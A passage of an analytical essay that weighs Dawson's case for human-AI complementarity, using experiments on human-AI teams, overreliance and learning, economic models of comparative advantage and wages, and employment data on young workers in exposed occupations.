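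In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that asks for information, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as the results come in. Microsoft AI announced the study in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the expected diagnosis in 83 per cent of 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36 per cent with textbooks and online references and 22 per cent without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent.

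Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians but did not test physicians working with it. The study therefore neither confirms nor refutes Dawson's claim, but it does show how much harder the claim has become to satisfy. If the errors were independent, a doctor who scores 36 per cent would have to settle about 90 per cent of disagreements correctly to improve on a system that scores 83 per cent. A specialist in the right field would probably score higher than 36 per cent, but Microsoft did not include specialist teams. The hospital study it plans next will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones, again without testing the two together.

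### A proof without a comparison group

When people and AI work together outside experiments, there is rarely a comparison group to show how either would have done alone. For example, an AI model might produce a mathematical proof that two experts then simplify, strengthen and publish.

Such a case would show that experts can add something to an AI proof, because the published result is stronger than the one the model first produced. It would not show that their help was necessary, since the model, or another one, might have simplified and strengthened the proof alone if asked. There would also be no record of what the experts could have achieved in the same time without the model, so the case could not establish synergy. It also would not show how often experts fail when they try to improve such proofs.

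### Overreliance and lost skill

Controlled experiments support Dawson's warning about overreliance. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business problem chosen so that GPT-4, then the leading model, would tend to give a plausible but wrong answer. About 84 per cent of the consultants without AI solved it, against 60 to 70 per cent of those with AI. On tasks that suited the model, AI made the consultants faster and improved their work. Current models might well solve that problem, but the danger remains wherever a model is wrong and its user cannot tell. The bookkeeper's gain depends on noticing such errors, which many of the consultants using AI failed to do.

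Single-session experiments also miss what happens to people's abilities afterwards. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their estimates do not cover learning or the retention of skills. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested how AI affects learning among nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutor version designed to give hints rather than answers, or without AI. The chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the tutor raised them by 127 per cent. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same as that group.

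In *Human-AI collaboration, thinking with machines, cognitive impact, decision architectures, and more*, Dawson distinguishes four effects of AI on thinking: negative, neutral, positive while a person is using it, and positive afterwards without it. Neither version in the Turkish experiment produced the fourth effect. The hints prevented the harm, which is evidence that design matters, but the large gains in practice did not carry over to the exam. School mathematics also differs from professional work, where people may already have the skill they are handing over to AI and the loss may take years to appear.

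### Is poor design to blame?

In the podcast episode *Cleotilde Gonzalez on human-AI complementary intelligence, theory of mind in teams* (October 2026), Dawson acknowledged that many experiments find the combination doing worse than AI alone, or sometimes than humans alone. He objected that many of them test a single context, "often with poor design", and then generalise. Gonzalez, who studies decision-making at Carnegie Mellon University, agreed that design was the central issue, but she insisted on distinguishing between improving on the person and improving on the AI. If AI does better alone, she said, one has to wonder why the human is there. She described complementarity as a goal that recent practice had not reached.

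Meta-analyses that pool hundreds of experiments largely answer the complaint about single contexts, but not the complaint about design, because pooling experiments doesn't correct a weakness that most of them share. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues examined in 2024, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Dawson recommends that kind of allocation and distrusts final approval by a human, so researchers had hardly tested his advice.

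The newer evidence is more favourable to Dawson on this point. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with some division of labour had better results compared with people alone and with whichever of people or AI did better alone. The link is only suggestive, because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many factors without correcting for their number, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. The format of the AI's advice can also have a large effect, as it did in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment. Neither the model's standard output nor a list of possible diagnoses made physicians detectably more accurate than working without AI.

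*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports at least one clear case of synergy, in an experiment on deciding how much stock to order. A conventional optimisation program made a recommendation, which went to a person, to a language model, or to a language model and then to a person. The program, model and person together scored about 10 per cent higher than the better of the other two arrangements, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment covered three demand scenarios, so it shows that synergy with a language model is possible, but not how common it is. The person made the final decision when all three worked together, so final human approval is not always a bad design.

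But designing a system for collaboration does not guarantee that people and AI together will outperform the AI alone. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomised trial of such a system with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each made a separate diagnosis, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of where they agreed and disagreed, which removes much of the risk that one simply copies the other. Clinicians averaged 85 per cent when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 per cent when they gave their own first, compared with 75 per cent using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent. The difference between the AI alone and clinicians working with it was not statistically significant, so the trial does not show that the clinicians made the results worse. It also gives no sign that they improved on what the AI achieved alone.

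*Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, by Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez, reports a test from Gonzalez's own laboratory in which the only design change was the AI's speed. Pairs of players prepared and delivered onion soup in a video game. The researchers divided the mixed pairs' score by that of the better same-kind pairs, either two humans or two AIs, so a ratio above 1 would mean synergy. The ratio was 0.13 with the AI at full speed and 0.75 when they slowed the same AI to human pace.

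At least part of that rise comes from an easier comparison rather than better design, because slowing the AI also removed the AI pairs' lead over the human pairs. Roessling and colleagues concluded that the mixed teams' overall performance had not improved, though the players did divide the work more clearly, with the AI handling more of the onions and people more of the plating and delivery. Pairs of fast AI players still produced the most soup. The AI had trained only with partners of its own speed, and training it with slower ones might help.

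Dawson's reply is reasonable if he can say beforehand what good design is. If he calls a design poor only after it has failed, no experiment could count against him. In a fair test, he or researchers who share his view would decide in advance how to divide the work in a range of ordinary jobs, then compare people alone, a current AI system alone and the two together, counting the cost of the person's time. If the combinations failed to beat the AI in most of those jobs, poor design would no longer be a good explanation. The case against him would be stronger if the shortfall grew with each better model, because the design would have stayed the same while the person's contribution shrank.

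## Will complementary AI keep human work plentiful? Economic theory and employment data

Whether human work stays plentiful depends on more than whether people or AI perform better. People can keep jobs that AI would do better, because employers also care about cost and customers may want to deal with a person. Even where people and AI do well together, jobs can be lost if the work then needs fewer people. Dawson discusses the future of work most fully in *Future Job Prosperity*, where he calls a good outcome "possible, perhaps even likely". He gives 13 reasons, which fall into four kinds.

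| Kind of reason | Dawson's reasons |
|---|---|
| Economic mechanisms | People and AI together get better results; AI raises the value of workers' skills; new jobs appear faster than old ones disappear; specialists are harder to replace; comparative advantage leaves work for people |
| Lasting human advantages | Working with AI draws out each person's distinctive abilities; people are adaptable; many roles need emotional connection; customers prefer people for many kinds of work |
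| Employers' incentives | Companies that complement their workers attract the best talent; companies that redesign work early gain an advantage |
| Hopes about policy and society | AI makes good education widely available; everyone has an interest in shared prosperity |

Some of these reasons are in tension. Dawson says AI usually helps less skilled workers most and so narrows the gap between them and experts. He also says specialists will become harder to replace, but an expert is easier to replace if AI lets a novice do the same work.

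Dawson's last reason, that companies need affluent customers and will therefore favour shared prosperity, is the weakest. A company that cuts its wage bill keeps the whole saving, while the resulting loss of sales is spread across every business in the economy, so each company can want prosperous customers and still leave it to others to pay them. Dawson concedes that the route to shared prosperity is "not clearly defined".

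### More work, but for whom?

Dawson also argued in an April 2025 conversation with Kunal Gupta that people who predict mass unemployment wrongly assume "a fixed amount of work", and that there is always more to do and create. Economists call the assumption of a fixed amount of work the lump-of-labour fallacy. Fortune (2026) reported the same argument from the venture capital firm a16z, which holds that when technology makes one thing cheaper, people find other things to want.

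History supports this. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) cites an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

But the argument shows only that there will be more work to do. If cheap bookkeeping leads café owners to want a new financial forecast every week, and AI produces the forecasts, the bookkeeper gets no extra hours. In the past, people got much of the new work because machines could not do it. Dawson needs to explain why people would still get new work that AI could also do, and his main explanation is comparative advantage.

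### Comparative advantage and the wage it allows

You have a comparative advantage in a task if you give up less other work to do it than someone else would. Suppose an AI system and a person can each write reports or make business plans.

| | AI | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in an hour | 100 | 2 |
| Plans in an hour | 10 | 1 |
| Reports given up to make one plan | 10 | 2 |

The AI is better at both making plans and writing reports, but the person should make plans. Each plan she takes over gives the AI time to write ten more reports, while she writes two fewer. The company gets the same number of plans and eight extra reports. Dawson is right that people can be useful even when AI is better at everything.

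She would still have work, but it probably wouldn't pay a living wage. Suppose anyone can rent as much AI as they want for $5 an hour. The AI makes ten plans an hour, so each costs $0.50, and a customer who cares only about the plan won't pay her more than that. She makes one plan an hour, so she can earn at most $0.50 an hour. Reports would earn her only $0.10 an hour, so plans are still her best choice, as the theory predicts.

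The cap on her price depends on how scarce AI is. If other users bid the price of an hour of AI up to $500, a plan costs $50 to make with AI, and she can charge up to that much for hers. The cap matters less if AI makes most of what she buys very cheap, though her rent may not fall. Dawson's conclusion that comparative advantage will leave "ample jobs" for humans doesn't cover what those jobs pay.

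Dawson does see part of the problem. He wrote that humans are currently far more energy-efficient than AI, and that if this changes, regulation may be needed to give people access to the resources they need to compete. This concession makes one of his main economic reasons depend on public policy. The problem could also arise while people still have their energy advantage, because a person who uses less energy than AI to make a plan may still earn only $0.50 an hour for it and be unable to pay for housing.

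### When AI can do all the work

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models the extreme case in which AI becomes able to do all economically valuable work and computing capacity keeps growing. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which does not. Bottleneck work might include energy production and science, and supplementary work might include hospitality and crafts.

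In the model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may stay entirely human. As with the $0.50 cap, a person's wage for either kind of work cannot exceed the cost of the computing needed to replace them.

Restrepo also explains why comparative advantage does not reserve a type of work for people. If AI wrote all the reports and people made all the plans, growing computing capacity would increase the number of reports while the number of plans stayed fixed. An economy that needs both would have to use AI to make plans too, and the cost of AI would then set the price of plans.

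As computing grows, labour's share of national income falls towards zero, yet total wages end up at least as high as before AI. Restrepo argues that a group of workers could in principle withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so a competitive economy must pay workers as a whole at least that much. Particular workers can still lose badly. The argument also fails if workers in the zone have to compete with the AI economy for something scarce, such as land or energy. Restrepo thinks the resulting loss would be limited, since AI would help expand the supply of such resources. Dawson's caveat about energy concerns the same problem.

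If further automation depends on better algorithms rather than more computing power, people who do the remaining human tasks can earn a large premium until AI can do the last of those tasks. Their wages then drop suddenly. High pay today for people who complement AI therefore does not rule out much lower pay later.

Restrepo's assumptions are strong, and less extreme ones give milder results. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the American economy in 2030. Unemployment stays within its historical range and wages hold steady or rise if AI at most roughly doubles the normal rate of economic growth. Knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer in the scenarios where growth is faster than any in history.

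Dawson's best reply to Restrepo is that customers will prefer people for some work even if machines do it equally well. AI cannot undercut a waiter if the customer is paying to be served by a person. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the economist Alex Imas expects a "relational sector" of such work to grow rapidly. Cheap home espresso machines did not close the coffee shops, and there are more baristas than ever. Restrepo doubts that the preference would survive a large enough difference in quality. Parents, for example, would probably not keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor just because it lacked the human touch.

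Both could be right about different jobs. But a preference for people protects the number of jobs better than it protects pay, because pay also depends on how many people can do the work. Acemoglu and colleagues compare school crossing guards, who typically earn about $40,000 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earn about $145,000. Both keep people safe, but almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard within days. If displaced office workers all turned to relational work, many would compete for jobs that are similarly quick to learn.

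### The economists' case for complementing workers

Several prominent economists share Dawson's preference for complementing workers but put less trust in employers. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University warns of a "Turing Trap", named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can imitate a person. Boston, writing in *AI and Society*, summarises the trap as a process in which automation lowers the value of what workers contribute, wealth and power gather in fewer hands, and those without power lose the means to improve their position. Brynjolfsson argued that technologists, executives and policymakers face excessive incentives to automate.

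Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Only technologies that create new tasks clearly meet this definition. Fibre-optic networks, for example, gave electricians new systems to install. Technologies that make workers faster at their existing tasks have an ambiguous effect, because prices may fall as output rises.

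This directly challenges Dawson's argument that augmentation can keep work plentiful. If AI lets each bookkeeper do the work of three and lower fees double the number of clients, the profession needs a third fewer bookkeepers. If the number of clients quadruples, it needs a third more. The result depends on customer demand, whatever employers intend.

Acemoglu and colleagues also challenge Dawson's belief that complementing people is more profitable than replacing them. Skilled workers whom a company cannot easily replace often earn more than they could elsewhere, and owners can gain by making them replaceable. For example, a workshop might have $100 a day to divide, with $60 going to skilled staff and $40 to the owners. If a machine reduces the total to $90 but lets the owners hire cheaper staff for $35, the owners get $55, even though the workshop has become less productive.

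The proposed remedies include tax reform, stronger competition, a voice for workers in how employers use AI, and public investment in AI for health care and education. Part of the case for them may soon weaken as AI agents improve. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be better at collaboration than at automation partly because it is unreliable, and an automated system has to be nearly flawless while an adviser does not. In a later essay, *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), David Autor and Neil Thompson describe a wider range of futures, from gradual automation to complete human obsolescence, and stress how hard it is to predict which occupations will thrive.

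### One person's automation, another's opportunity

In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue that automating one task can augment people who do other tasks, and that the effect on inequality depends mostly on whose tasks AI takes over. They therefore reject judging AI by whether its designers meant to automate. If software handles the difficult tax rules, a clerk who is good with clients can do work that once required a trained bookkeeper. The bookkeeper loses her wage premium, but many clerks gain. If all the workers are already skilled, however, wages could fall, according to the Rotman School of Management's account of the argument.

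Joshua Gans's *WTF is pro-worker AI* has since applied the objection to the pro-worker proposals. Gans argues that expertise commands high pay partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads it widely also makes it cheaper. Education does the same, yet it isn't called anti-worker. He adds that a technology's effects are hard to predict and that governments should identify a market failure before they act. The point about scarcity is strong, and it applies equally to Dawson's hope that AI will raise less skilled workers while specialists keep their pay premium. The demand for a market failure is less damaging, because it would be a market failure if owners automated to capture their workers' pay at the expense of output. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that companies do choose tasks to automate for this reason, though the size of the effect with current AI is unclear.

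Dawson's appeal to leaders has an advantage over policy when the same technology can be used well or badly. Acemoglu and colleagues compare an AI assistant that guides custodial workers through their tasks with the app that Amazon uses to manage its delivery drivers. They guess that the technology is much the same and say the difference is in intention, since the assistant is meant to support workers' autonomy and the app to enforce central control. A tax inspector would struggle to tell the two apart, but the managers who choose the settings know which purpose they have in mind, and they can act without waiting for legislation.

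The appeal is weakest where good intentions cost money or the harm falls outside the company. A generous employer cannot raise the $0.50 price of a plan, and it owes nothing to bookkeepers whom a rival's software has put out of work. If most income came to flow to the owners of computing, as in Restrepo's model, no company board could provide the remedies he mentions, which are a universal income or treating computing as a public resource.

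### How people use AI

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes an Economic Index that sorts conversations with Claude into automation and augmentation. In automation, Claude completes a task, such as translating a document, with little input from the user. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that automation made up 77 per cent of use by businesses that build Claude into their own software through its programming interface, compared with about 50 per cent of use on the Claude.ai website.

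How much people delegate also depends on the product. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), people who wrote a blog post or article with Claude in a chat typically went through 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, an agent tool, the typical session that produced one had a single human prompt.

Dawson has cited the index's distinction to contrast people who just tell AI to do things with people who learn and iterate. But the distinction describes a conversation, not its effect on someone's job. A bookkeeper who has Claude translate a letter, for example, has automated a task without endangering her job. Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 users and linked their answers to how they used Claude. Those who automated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, and the most likely to feel that AI had made their skills more valuable. But these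 were frequent users, about 30 per cent of them in computing and mathematical jobs, so their optimism is weak evidence about the prospects of people whom a company no longer needs to hire.

### Young workers in the United States

The best evidence on those people comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month and ranked occupations by AI exposure, meaning how many of their tasks AI could affect. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Relative to November 2022 levels, young workers' employment in the exposed group was therefore 19 per cent lower than in the rest, which is the study's headline figure. Experienced workers showed no comparable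 gap, and the study found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Young workers were not leaving exposed jobs at a higher rate, so the gap came from reduced hiring.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then used the Economic Index to separate automating use from complementary use, which they no longer call "augmentative" because augmentation has a different technical meaning in economics. For the youngest workers, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) of automating use. More complementary use was not associated with such a decline. Among workers aged 41 to 49, employment growth was about 2.4 percentage points higher for each additional standard deviation of complementary use.

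This is the most encouraging employment evidence for Dawson, but it does not test his claim about leaders' choices. The study compares occupations, and AI may be able to do the junior work in one occupation and not in another, regardless of what executives intend. To test his claim, researchers would have to compare companies that employ similar people but use AI differently. Even that is difficult, because the companies that choose to adopt AI may already have been growing faster or planning to hire less. The pattern for complementary use is also less clear. Young workers' employment fell in the occupations with the most automating use, but employment followed no clear order when Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations by complementary use, whether they used the original release of the index or the later ones.

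It is also uncertain whether AI caused the gap. The gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is about 18 percentage points. It shrinks to 9 after adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Education might explain the gap instead of AI, or AI might be affecting occupations with more graduates most because it is good at the written knowledge that colleges teach. Exposed and less exposed occupations were also diverging at times before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data. However, the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously cause a decline concentrated among young workers and in occupations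 where AI is used to automate tasks.

### France, Canada and the missing junior jobs

Findings from other countries differ. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to a November report by Head Topics. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a wider slowdown. A fall in youth hiring is therefore poor evidence, on its own, of an effect of AI. The Canadian result does not refute the American one, however, because the three countries differ in their labour laws and data.

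Employers' accounts fit the American pattern. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior technical positions have made up a smaller share of the company's hiring. By August, Anthropic's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Companies that buy or make Claude are not typical employers, but they may be experiencing changes that will reach others later.

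A company can follow much of Dawson's advice, dismissing nobody and giving its experienced staff AI that makes them more valuable, and still stop recruiting beginners. In July 2026, Dawson shared an argument by the Brookings researcher Niam Yaraghi that today's gains from AI depend on the judgement of people trained before it arrived, and that companies are cutting back the junior roles in which people build that judgement. Dawson called this "the central human-capability design problem of the decade". It is also hard for individual leaders to solve, because a company that pays to train beginners may lose them to a rival that did not.
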